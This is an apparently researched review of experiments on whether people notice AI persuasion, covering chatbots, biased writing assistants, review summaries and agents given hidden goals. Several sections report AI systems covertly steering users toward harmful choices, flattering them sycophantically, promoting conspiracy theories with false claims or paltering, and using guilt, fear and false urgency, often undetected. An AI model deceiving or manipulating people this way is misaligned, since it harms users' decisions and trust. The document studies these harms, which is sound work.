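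The 44 per cent figure is at least hard to reconcile with the idea that people routinely deny being influenced. It is more than double the share who admitted being influenced in the trolley experiment, though the questions differed. Participants in that experiment had made a single yes-or-no judgement, while those in the policy discussions could answer yes if their view of any one of several proposals had shifted slightly. People may also find it easier to admit that a discussion of tax policy changed their views than that a stranger's advice changed their sense of right and wrong.

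### When people feel they have learned something

Some evidence suggests that people notice when a conversation is persuasive. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as child poverty or facial recognition, without revealing this aim. The second experiment, in March 2026, used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that they had learned new information.

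The first experiment had 15 conditions, each combining one of five models with one of three types of persuasive conversation. Conditions with higher average ratings for learning also had larger effects on support for the petition, with a correlation of 0.87. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.85.

Participants in the second experiment also rated how strongly they had experienced the effects each strategy was meant to produce, such as an emotional response or anticipated regret at not acting. Each strategy generally scored highest on the effect it was designed to create, so people seem to have had a fair idea of what kind of appeal they had heard.

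Ratings for learning did not predict how much conversations increased petition signing. Conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, but the correlations between learning and this effect were −0.15 and −0.16, respectively. Presenting facts about the issue was one of the most effective strategies for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

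These weak correlations are uncertain. With 15 conditions, a correlation of −0.15 has an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.39, and with eight the interval is wider. The strategies also differed little in how well they got people to sign, with effects ranging from 16.2 to 23.7 points, so there was little variation for the learning ratings to correlate with. The results show that feeling uninformed by a conversation does not guarantee that it had no effect on one's behaviour, but they do not show that feeling informed and changing one's behaviour are unrelated.

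The conversations mostly changed the attitudes of people who did not already support the petition and the behaviour of people who did. A woman who had always agreed with a petition but signed it only because of the chatbot would be right to say that her opinion had not changed, so asking only about her opinion would miss the chatbot's influence.

### From averages to individuals

A high correlation across conditions does not mean that individuals can judge how far they moved. Imagine an experiment with three types of conversation:

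| Conversation | Average rating for learning | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2 points |
| B | 60 | 5 points |
| C | 70 | 8 points |

Across the three conversations, the correlation between average reported learning and average opinion change is 1. Suppose that within each group, reported learning has a standard deviation of 25 and opinion change has a standard deviation of 15, and that those who say they learned most are no more likely than the others in their group to have changed their minds. The correlation among all the participants is then only about 0.05. Averaging over hundreds of people removes almost all the differences between individuals, which are what matter to someone wondering whether a conversation has influenced her.

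Correlations also don't show errors that everyone shares. If everyone noticed only a fifth of their change, their reports could still correlate perfectly with it. Learning is also different from felt change, since someone can learn a lot from a conversation and still believe that her opinion stayed the same.

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked about influence more directly. Their 304 American participants each judged 24 claims, half of them factual and half matters of opinion, using a slider from 0 to 100. After each judgement they read a single AI response, which was correct if the claim was factual, and gave a new answer. They then rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI had influenced their decision. The researchers varied how detailed the responses were and how confident they sounded. The averages were:

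| Task or tone | Movement towards the AI's position | Rated influence of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 15.4 | 66.6 |
| Opinions | 10.9 | 54.5 |
| Hesitant tone | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| Neutral tone | 15.6 | 63.1 |
| Very confident tone | 13.2 | 61.9 |

The two columns are in different units, so a rated influence of 60 does not mean that someone felt she had moved 60 points. But the two tasks fall in the same order in both columns, and so do the three tones. The match is less close in the statistical models, which hold other factors constant. For responses with little detail, a very confident tone raised rated influence by 6.0 points and a neutral tone by 3.5, but the neutral tone moved beliefs further.

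People were much less sensitive to another difference in how far they moved. With other factors held constant, participants moved about 25 points further towards the AI's position when they thought it disagreed with them than when they thought it agreed, but their ratings of its influence differed by only about 4 points. Wu and colleagues write that people reported less influence when they perceived disagreement, but the sign of the coefficient suggests that people reported more, if the researchers coded agreement as in their other models.

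Participants may have had good reason for those ratings. A person who already agrees with the AI has less room to move towards it, and may feel that its support influenced her decision even if her answer barely changed. Rated influence is closer to felt change than rated learning is, but it can also reflect this kind of support. Participants can't have given mismatched ratings because they forgot their first answer, since the slider showed it while they gave their second.

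### When an AI seems persuasive

How persuasive people find an AI may have little to do with how far it moves them. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o for an average of about ten minutes. The researchers told the model to maintain that feminism has not gone far enough, told it to maintain that feminism has gone too far, or gave it no position. They never told it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their views aloud without a conversation. All 616 participants rated their opinion before and after, from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far").

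Compared with the control group, people who heard the AI argue that feminism has not gone far enough moved 0.96 points towards that view. Those who heard it argue the opposite moved 0.38 points towards its position. Those who talked to the AI with no assigned position moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Yet people's ratings of how persuasive the AI was did not differ significantly between the three types of conversation.

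If people had based those ratings on how far they had moved, the first conversation should have scored highest. But ratings that are "not significantly different" are not necessarily equal, and people may find an argument persuasive because they already agree with it. Even if the average ratings had been identical, the people who moved furthest within each group might still have given the highest ratings.

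Frantzi and colleagues also looked for sycophancy, which they defined as reinforcing a user's opinion while avoiding any real challenge to it. A second AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assessed each transcript after the researchers had checked its judgements against their own on a sample. In sycophantic conversations, participants rated the AI as 1.70 points more persuasive, felt that it agreed with them more and enjoyed the conversation more. But sycophancy was not associated with opinion change (estimated difference −0.05 points, p = 0.839).

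That estimate is imprecise because Gemini detected sycophancy in between 87 and 98 per cent of conversations, depending on the position the AI took, which left few others for comparison. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.54 to 0.44 points, so the effect could be as large as that of the AI that argued feminism has gone too far. The researchers also did not assign sycophancy at random, and an AI may have been more likely to flatter people who were already enjoying the conversation.

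*DeliberationBench* found something similar. Participants rated DeepSeek V3.1 as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower than other models on most measures, but Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how the models affected opinions. So a dull or irritating conversation about the congestion charge might move the woman with the chatbot as far as one she found compelling.

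### Losing track of the AI's position

People cannot judge whether an AI persuaded them if they are mistaken about which side it took. Wu and colleagues asked participants, with the response still on the screen, whether the AI thought the claim was true or false, or whether it agreed or disagreed with the opinion. Participants answered incorrectly in 712 trials (9.8 per cent). Mistakes were more common when they had been unsure of their own view.

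Some of these mistakes were probably careless clicks. The question had only two answers, so participants who guessed would have been right half the time, and guessing in a fifth of the trials would produce an error rate of nearly 10 per cent. But carelessness does not easily explain why participants moved away from the AI's actual position 75 per cent of the time when they misread it, compared with 13 per cent when they read it correctly. Many seem to have moved towards the position they thought the AI was arguing for.

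Such a person may be right that the AI influenced her but wrong about the direction, reporting that it persuaded her when she had moved away from its position. Across all trials, participants moved against the AI's actual position 19.3 per cent of the time, but against the position they thought it held only 12.2 per cent of the time. Some apparent resistance to AI is therefore due to people misunderstanding its position.

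All of these were single responses. In a conversation, the AI's position can change too, which makes it harder to tell who persuaded whom. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 Americans to consider one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. One group read a statement opposing their view and could search the web. Two other groups debated a version of GPT-4o that began on the opposite side, and in one of these groups the chatbot also had personal information about the participant.

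After the debate, the researchers had the chatbot rate its own position in light of the conversation. The average changes on a five-point scale, ignoring direction, were:

| Group | Change in people's ratings | Change in the AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Debated with the standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated with the personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Jiang and colleagues warn that people who misperceive these shifts may underestimate the AI's influence on them. But participants' views barely moved, so the results don't show that they changed their minds considerably without noticing. People who debated with a chatbot changed their ratings by only 0.12 or 0.18 points more than people who read a statement. With 82 to 84 people in each group, differences that small could easily be due to chance. The AI's position shifted more, so participants had more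 opportunity to misjudge its shift than their own.

The debates may still have influenced people, because the people in the comparison who read a statement had also met an opposing argument. In 133 of the 166 debates, the two sides ended up closer together without swapping positions, and in 89 of those 133 the chatbot moved further than the person. Someone who finishes a debate in agreement with an AI might assume that it persuaded her when it had actually shifted to her view, and so overestimate how much she had changed.

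### What each study compares

To find out whether individuals know how far they moved, researchers have to compare each person's felt change with the same person's measured change. The tests of memory for beliefs about spanking and opinions of politicians did this, but they did not involve AI. The experiments with AI differ in how close they come:

| Study | What people reported | How it relates to measured change |
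|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues | What they would have judged without the advice | Compared between groups with opposite advice; no initial view recorded |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Whether the conversation changed any of their views | Reported separately, as overall figures |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | How much they had learned | Compared across conditions |
| Frantzi and colleagues | How persuasive the AI was | Compared across conditions |
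| Wu and colleagues | How much the AI influenced each decision | Analysed in separate statistical models |
| Jiang and colleagues | How much their opinion had changed | Both collected from every participant |

Hewitt and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues all collected the answers needed to compare felt and actual change for each person. Even if the two matched, that would not show that people knew how much of the change the AI had caused. To test that, researchers would also need to ask the control group whether their views had changed.

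## Do people notice the influence of AI writing suggestions and summaries?

Most people who write with a biased AI assistant say it did not influence them, although on average their opinions shift towards its position. People who read AI summaries of product reviews also tend to understate how much the summaries changed their ratings. It is less clear whether these people notice the influence, because they could have other reasons for not reporting it.

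When a chatbot argues for a congestion charge, the user can see that it is making a case, so she has a reason to ask whether it changed her mind. Suppose instead that the woman in the worked example is emailing her council about the charge, and her email program suggests how to finish her sentences. She types "I think the charge" and pauses, and the program suggests in grey text that it would make the streets safer for children. Even if she ignores the suggestion, she is now thinking about children's safety, and the email she sends will have her name on it. A summary gives her even less to notice. If she reads an AI summary of other residents' comments, she may treat it as a plain report of what they think, though a different summary of the same comments could have left her with a different impression.

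### Opinions about social media

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual way of studying such suggestions in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad. Of those whose assistant praised social media, 45 per cent later said that it is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. The critical assistant shifted opinions about as far the other way. Both effects were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

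The researchers then asked people whether the assistant had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument". About 34 per cent of those whose view the assistant had supported agreed, compared with about 20 per cent of those whose view it had opposed. Even in the second group, more than half called its suggestions balanced and reasonable.

As in the trolley experiment, many of the people who denied being influenced could have been right, since a rise from 35 to 45 per cent requires only 10 in every 100 people to change their minds. The question also covers several things, so someone might agree because the assistant gave her a good phrase, even if she didn't think it had changed her opinion.

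Participants' memories of their earlier views are better evidence of whether they noticed. Jakesch and colleagues asked people at the end of the study what they had thought before taking part. They had not asked beforehand because stating a position might have made people stick to it. Since people were assigned at random, the groups should have started with the same average opinion, but the assistants shifted recalled views too, by 14 per cent of a standard deviation. If that figure compares people who had an assistant with the control group, recalled views moved about two-thirds as far as current views, much as they did among the students who read about spanking. If it compares the two assistants with each other, recalled views moved about a third as far. Either way, some people seem to have believed that they had held their new opinion all along, though others may have wanted to be consistent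 with their earlier survey answers.

### Essays on five political topics

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues applied the method to five political topics in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). Their two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

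In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some had no help. Others had an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests, which they could insert by pressing the tab key. A third group had no assistant but read a list of the model's arguments before writing. A survey afterwards mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise the study's purpose. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who had no help. The assistant also had a larger effect than the list.

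So the arguments alone do not account for the whole effect. People who read a list can see that it presents one side, but people using the assistant see the same arguments as possible endings to their own sentences, which could make the influence harder to recognise. Timing could also matter, because the list appeared once, before people started writing, while the suggestions kept appearing as they decided what to write. People can also come to believe what they have written themselves.

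According to Dolan, opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent of people who accepted no suggestions. People choose whether to accept suggestions, so this group may have differed from the others from the start. But that probably makes the finding stronger, because people who accepted fewer suggestions in the social media experiment tended to disagree with the assistant. If refusing suggestions does not prevent the influence, the woman writing to her council cannot use the number of phrases she accepted to judge how much the assistant affected her.

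For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the views of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote their essays. This provided a baseline, and people had probably forgotten their exact answers by the time they wrote. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking (extracting oil and gas from rock by injecting fluid at high pressure). UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports that the assistant, which now used GPT-4, took left-wing positions on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right-wing positions on the other two. Opinions moved towards the assistant's position, while those of the control group did not shift.

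Few people seem to have noticed the AI's influence. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Dolan writes that most denied that it had influenced their thinking or arguments.

It is unlikely that all of those denials are correct. Suppose that 30 per cent of people admitted being influenced (an invented figure) and that nobody else moved. To produce an average shift of nearly half a point, that 30 per cent would have to have moved by about 1.5 points on average, on a scale only four points long. A more direct test would use the second experiment's data to compare the people who denied being influenced with the control group. If the deniers moved further towards the assistant's position than the control group did, some of them were wrong.

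The researchers expected people to resist the bias if they knew about it. They warned some participants in the second experiment before the task and told others immediately after it. Neither made a detectable difference to the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying "nothing helped".

The experiment may have been too small to detect a small benefit from the warnings. If it had four groups of equal size (control, no warning, warning before and warning after), each would have had about 274 people. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 0.17 points. A warning that reduced a half-point shift by a quarter, or 0.125 points, might go undetected. Some warnings in other experiments have worked, so this result may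 depend on what the warning said and when people saw it.

If the people who learned of the bias afterwards had kept their new opinions only because they thought the assistant was neutral, the news should have made some of them reconsider. They may not have known how much to correct for, or they may have found the arguments convincing whatever their source. Naaman told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. This would also give him a record of his initial view, which most users of a writing assistant lack.

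### Summaries of product reviews

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each source of information moved people's opinions, then asked them how helpful each source had been. The researchers asked 278 Americans to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and rubbish bags for a friend. Participants first saw each product's Amazon description. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. The researchers edited Amazon's summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each, and also varied whether the reviews were positive or negative. At each of the three stages, participants rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it.

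On average, a summary moved people's feelings about a product 0.64 points in the summary's direction. In the statistical model, the shift was about 0.9 points when the summary came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after. Overall, summaries did not influence people more than reviews did. Their effects did not clearly differ when the two agreed, and when they conflicted, people's feelings moved about 0.7 points further towards the reviews.

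After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. Wang and colleagues compared this ranking with how much participants' ratings changed after each source. In about two-thirds of cases, people ranked the summary and the reviews in the order of their actual influence. They rarely gave the summary too much credit (4.8 per cent of observations for intention to buy and 5.5 per cent for feelings). They far more often ranked the reviews higher when the summary had moved them more (27.8 and 28.3 per cent).

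Much of this imbalance arises because people ranked the summary above the reviews in only 15.6 per cent of observations. Assuming that this share and the error rates describe the same observations, the figures for intention to buy work out as follows:

| | Ranked the summary higher | Ranked the reviews higher |
|---|---|---|
| The summary moved them more | 10.8% | 27.8% |
| The reviews moved them more | 4.8% | 56.6% |

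Participants were wrong 31 per cent of the time when they ranked the summary higher and 33 per cent of the time when they ranked the reviews higher. Someone who always named the reviews would have been right in 61.4 per cent of cases, not far below the participants' 67.4 per cent. But when the summary had actually moved them more, participants ranked it higher only 28 per cent of the time, so on this measure they did tend to underrate summaries.

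Wang and colleagues report that the summary had the larger influence in 27 to 28 per cent of cases, but the table implies about 39 per cent. If the error rates are right, the lower figure must be wrong, because it would mean that people never correctly ranked the summary first. It is also unclear how the figures account for ties. Some ties must have occurred, since between 23 and 60 per cent of ratings did not change at all, depending on the source and on whether the two sources agreed.

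A larger difficulty is that helpfulness is only a stand-in for felt change. A participant might read in the summary that customers find the rubbish bags flimsy and lower her rating by two points, then read four complaints about split bags and leave her rating unchanged. By the researchers' measure, the whole change came from the summary. Yet she might sensibly call the reviews more helpful, because their details convinced her the summary was right. If she had read the reviews first, the researchers would probably have credited them with the same two points. Some of the 28 per cent may therefore reflect a reasonable judgement about evidence rather than a mistake about influence.

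People did have some insight into what had influenced them. Sources that they ranked higher tended to have changed their ratings more. The correlations were weak, between 0.22 and 0.25 in magnitude, and about equal for summaries and reviews. However, coarse scales and frequent zeros would weaken them even if people knew exactly what had influenced them. Wang and colleagues describe this unplanned analysis as exploratory.

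### Is "unaware" the right word?

Suppose the woman who wrote to her council says that the assistant had no influence on her, when in fact it shifted her opinion. She may not know that her opinion moved. She may know that it moved but believe that she reasoned her way there. Or she may suspect that the assistant swayed her and prefer not to say so, because she likes to think of herself as independent. The usual survey questions cannot tell these cases apart, since she would give the same answer in all of them. Two further measures might:

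| Why she denies being influenced | Her recalled view | Effect of a reward for an accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| She does not know that her opinion moved | Close to her current view | Little |
| She credits her own reasoning | Close to her recorded initial view | Little |
| She is protecting her self-image | Could be either | She admits more influence |

The shifted memories in the social media experiment suggest that some people did not know their opinion had changed. The fact that people called the suggestions balanced is weaker evidence of this, because people persuaded by one-sided arguments will naturally find them reasonable.

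Some of the evidence for the self-image explanation comes from older research on experts. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes an experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices in property listings. The prices swayed estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the students admitted it while the agents largely denied it. The agents may have been protecting their professional reputations. They also had more experience of judging properties on their features, so they may have sincerely believed they had relied on those. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

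Interviews also suggest that people credit their own reasoning. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written about social media with a biased assistant, and played back a recording of each session that included the suggestions. The writers had not noticed the assistant's influence and felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. In an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions, topics raised by the suggestions were much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. Part of that link may come from writers influencing the suggestions, because the model bases each one on what the writer has already typed. The writers could indeed reject any sentence, but Requarth points out that spotting a bad suggestion is a different skill from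 noticing that one's sense of the whole problem has changed.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Each specialist analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. At four points there were two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The specialists chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Afterwards, over half felt that the recommendation belonged more to them than to the agent. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Forgetting cannot explain these results, because the specialists could correctly recall most of their choices.

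People who justify a method normally talk about its merits, so specialists who didn't mention the agent weren't necessarily denying its influence. They may also have described their reasoning correctly. But if nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it, the coin flip determined about 72 per cent of these choices. In those cases, the specialist would have chosen the other option if the agent had favoured it, and could probably have justified that choice just as well.

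## Can people tell manipulation by an AI from persuasion?

People often cannot tell manipulation by an AI from persuasion. In several experiments, they rated AI systems that were misleading them almost as highly as honest ones, and sometimes more highly. People notice tactics that are rude, needy or controlling, but they are much less suspicious of flattery, curiosity and false facts.

### Three accounts of manipulation

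Philosophers broadly agree that manipulating people differs from giving them good reasons, but they disagree about how. Suppose the woman in the worked example mentions that she has small children, and the chatbot replies that a car injured a child near her home last year. This is true, and it makes her more supportive of the congestion charge. Has the chatbot manipulated her?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman about a particular accident because she is a mother. If she can see that it is influencing her this way, it is not manipulating her. By this definition, successful manipulation goes unnoticed while it is happening, so no experiment could find people who notice it as it happens, though they could still discover it later.

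Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also surveys accounts that focus on what the influence does to a person's reasoning. If manipulation bypasses or subverts reason, the chatbot's reply is manipulative if it frightens her so much that she stops weighing the costs of the charge, but not if it draws her attention to a benefit she had overlooked. She may notice this kind of manipulation herself if she feels rushed or cannot say why she changed her mind. Lies are harder to catch. If the accident never happened, her reasoning about it may still be flawless, and she cannot discover the lie by introspection, so she would have to look the accident up.

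Klenk's 2022 article on online manipulation describes it as "sometimes hidden, always careless". In his view, manipulators want to have an effect and do not care whether their influence reveals good reasons to the other person. Whether a message is manipulative therefore depends on why the speaker chose it. One chatbot might mention the accident because it bears on the decision, and another because frightened parents are easy to persuade. The woman would read the same sentence and feel the same worry in both cases. It may be odd to say that a chatbot cares about anything, but its instructions and training can still favour messages that give good reasons or simply messages that persuade, and most users have no way to find out which.

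The accounts also differ over open pressure. A man who sulks until his friend agrees to stay at home hides nothing, so he is not manipulating her if manipulation has to be hidden. He may be manipulating her if manipulation only has to subvert her reasoning or show indifference to good reasons. This affects how to read the experiments, because the hidden-influence account leaves out the tactics that people notice most easily.

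Unlike users, researchers write the AI's instructions, so they can compare what it was told to do with what participants notice.

### Agents with hidden objectives

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI agents. Each person considered three imaginary situations, which were either financial, such as buying a product, or emotional, such as resolving a conflict. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that did not exist or coping through self-blame. The neutral agent tried to help the user. The second agent had a hidden objective to steer the user towards a harmful option, and the third had the same objective and a set of psychological tactics for achieving it. Participants rated the options before and after the conversation.

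| | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned ulterior motives | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
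| Switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the agent helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned ulterior motives | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The abstract gives different figures for switches to a harmful option in financial decisions (35.8 per cent with the neutral agent and 62.3 per cent with the hidden-objective agent), but the effect sizes in the paper match those in the table.

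The researchers did not ask about ulterior motives, so the last row of each half counts only people who raised the subject themselves. The percentages fit groups of 37 to 41 people, which add up to 233. If those sizes are right, 23 of the 154 people with a manipulative agent mentioned ulterior motives, compared with 1 of the 79 with the neutral agent. People who volunteered a suspicion were therefore nearly always right, but a person's silence was only weak evidence that their agent was neutral. Some participants may have had suspicions they didn't mention. A direct question would probably have revealed more of these, though it might also have prompted people to suspect the neutral agent.

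Sabour and colleagues conclude from the helpfulness ratings that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. This is reasonable for most of the comparisons. But in the financial tasks, about 8 of 38 people did not find the agent with tactics helpful, compared with 1 of 40 for the neutral agent. A gap that size would arise by chance in only about one in 75 experiments. Helpfulness is also a loose measure of trust in someone's motives, since a shopper can find a salesman helpful while knowing that he earns a commission.

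Giving the agent tactics seems to have made it more conspicuous but not more effective. In the financial tasks, the number of people who mentioned ulterior motives rose from about 5 to 11, while harmful choices stayed level. The rise could be due to chance in groups this small, but there is no sign that the extra suspicion protected people as a group.

Mentions of ulterior motives differed much less between the agents in the emotional tasks than in the financial ones, and the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). One possible explanation is that the agent used different tactics. It used what the researchers call pleasure induction in 45.8 per cent of its emotional responses and 29.8 per cent of its financial ones, and it hardly ever created urgency in the emotional tasks. People may also be more likely to suspect someone who recommends a product than someone who offers comfort,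 because the motive for recommending a product is obvious. But the decisions were imaginary, and people might look harder for a hidden motive if they were spending their own money.

### Arguments for conspiracy theories

A stricter test is whether people can tell when an AI is giving them bad evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI model then argued for or against the theory. The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with instructions to make only accurate arguments. Another AI system checked the models' factual claims.

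| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief: arguing for | Change in belief: arguing against | False claims: arguing for | False claims: arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

There was no control group, so the measured changes may not be due entirely to the conversations. In earlier studies of this kind, people who talked with an AI about a different topic hardly changed their beliefs.

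In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, though debunking more often produced large changes. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for it.

In the first experiment, people who talked with the conspiracy-promoting model rated it more highly than people who talked with the debunking model rated theirs. They found its arguments stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), even though its claims were false more than twice as often. They also found it more collaborative and said it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10). Trust in generative AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the conspiracy-promoting ones and 0.37 after the debunking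 ones. The second experiment produced similar ratings, though the difference in trust was no longer statistically significant.

In the first two experiments, participants preferred the model that misled them. Costello and colleagues suggest that the debunking model seemed more adversarial because it challenged a theory that participants found partly credible. An argument for a conspiracy theory may also contain more surprises. But in a pooled analysis of all four experiments, participants rated the debunking model higher and trusted it more. The later experiments may have reversed the pattern, or the paper may give the wrong sign for the effect, so the finding is secure only for the first two.

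Participants gave both models almost the same rating for bias, close to the midpoint of the scale. These ratings were not necessarily wrong, because the researchers had told both models to argue for one side. A person could correctly recognise that a model was arguing for one side without knowing that a quarter of its evidence was false. On accounts of manipulation that focus on reasoning, the false evidence is what makes that version manipulative, and nothing about the experience of reading it reveals that the evidence is false.

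Checking each claim would not always help either. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the model arguing for a conspiracy raised belief in it by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a model can mention secret programmes that a government really ran and leave out the evidence that the alleged one never existed.

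The fourth experiment tested newer models, and whether users were misled depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 16 to 23 points when told to promote it. Gemini raised it by 16.1 points even though 88.6 per cent of its claims were false. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

In a later conversation, an AI told people that the first one had misled them and rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Because the correction told people both that the model had deceived them and that particular claims were wrong, it is unclear which lowered belief. In the writing-assistant experiment, telling people about the bias did not undo the shift, which suggests that the rebuttals may have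 mattered more. Some participants may also have lowered their ratings because they could tell the researchers expected it. But many seem to have been willing to give up the belief once they knew what was wrong with the evidence.

People were also more cautious in public than in private. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Talking with Claude or Grok raised the share who would post in favour of the conspiracy theory by less than 9 percentage points, and neither rise was clearly different from zero. Debunking conversations lowered that share by 23.9 points across the models. People may have sensed that their new belief was shaky, or they may have worried about looking foolish.

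### Counting manipulative cues

Someone reading the transcript may be able to spot manipulation that the person in the conversation missed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, and treats it as a harm even when it fails. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investments or chose between two food supplements. They then talked with Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided information cards.

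In every AI conversation, the researchers gave Gemini a covert goal of moving the person towards one option. They also told it to use manipulative cues in half of the conversations, and not to deceive people or invent information in the other half. An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the person's surroundings (such as the news media), casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. The researchers measured the share of Gemini's responses that contained at least one of these cues.

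When Gemini was instructed to use the manipulative cues, 30.3 per cent of its responses contained one, compared with 8.8 per cent without the instruction. This increase made no detectable difference to how many people switched sides. Among people who started out against Gemini's position on a policy, 49 per cent switched in conversations with the instruction and 46 per cent in those without it, compared with 31 per cent of those who read the cards.

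People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely when Gemini maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their surroundings. No cue predicted whether people signed a petition or donated money. Appeals to fear and guilt may put people off, but Gemini may also have used them when someone was already resisting, which would make them look less effective than they are. The researchers did not assign individual cues at random, so they cannot separate these explanations. Most of the persuasion may have come from the one-sided arguments in both kinds of conversation, with the cues adding little.

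Measurement error could also hide a relationship. The AI judge was 95 per cent accurate on clear examples but only 57 per cent on a harder set, where ordinary readers' labels were treated as the correct answers. When experts labelled a few of the hard cases, they agreed with the AI judge only slightly more than chance would predict (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed with the ordinary readers no better than chance (−0.046), even though those readers could consult written definitions and examples. So people struggle to agree on what counts as manipulative in borderline cases, even when they have a transcript and no stake in the argument.

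Akbulut and colleagues did not ask participants whether they felt manipulated. The closest measures were participants' ratings, from 1 to 5, of two statements: that the chatbot gave a balanced and objective perspective, and that its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. Both statements were false in every AI conversation because Gemini always had a covert goal.

| Task and instructions | Opponents who switched | "Balanced" | "Priority was helping me" |
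|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, goal only | 46% | 3.70 | 3.64 |
| Policy, goal and cues | 49% | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Finance, goal only | 62% | 3.56 | 3.80 |
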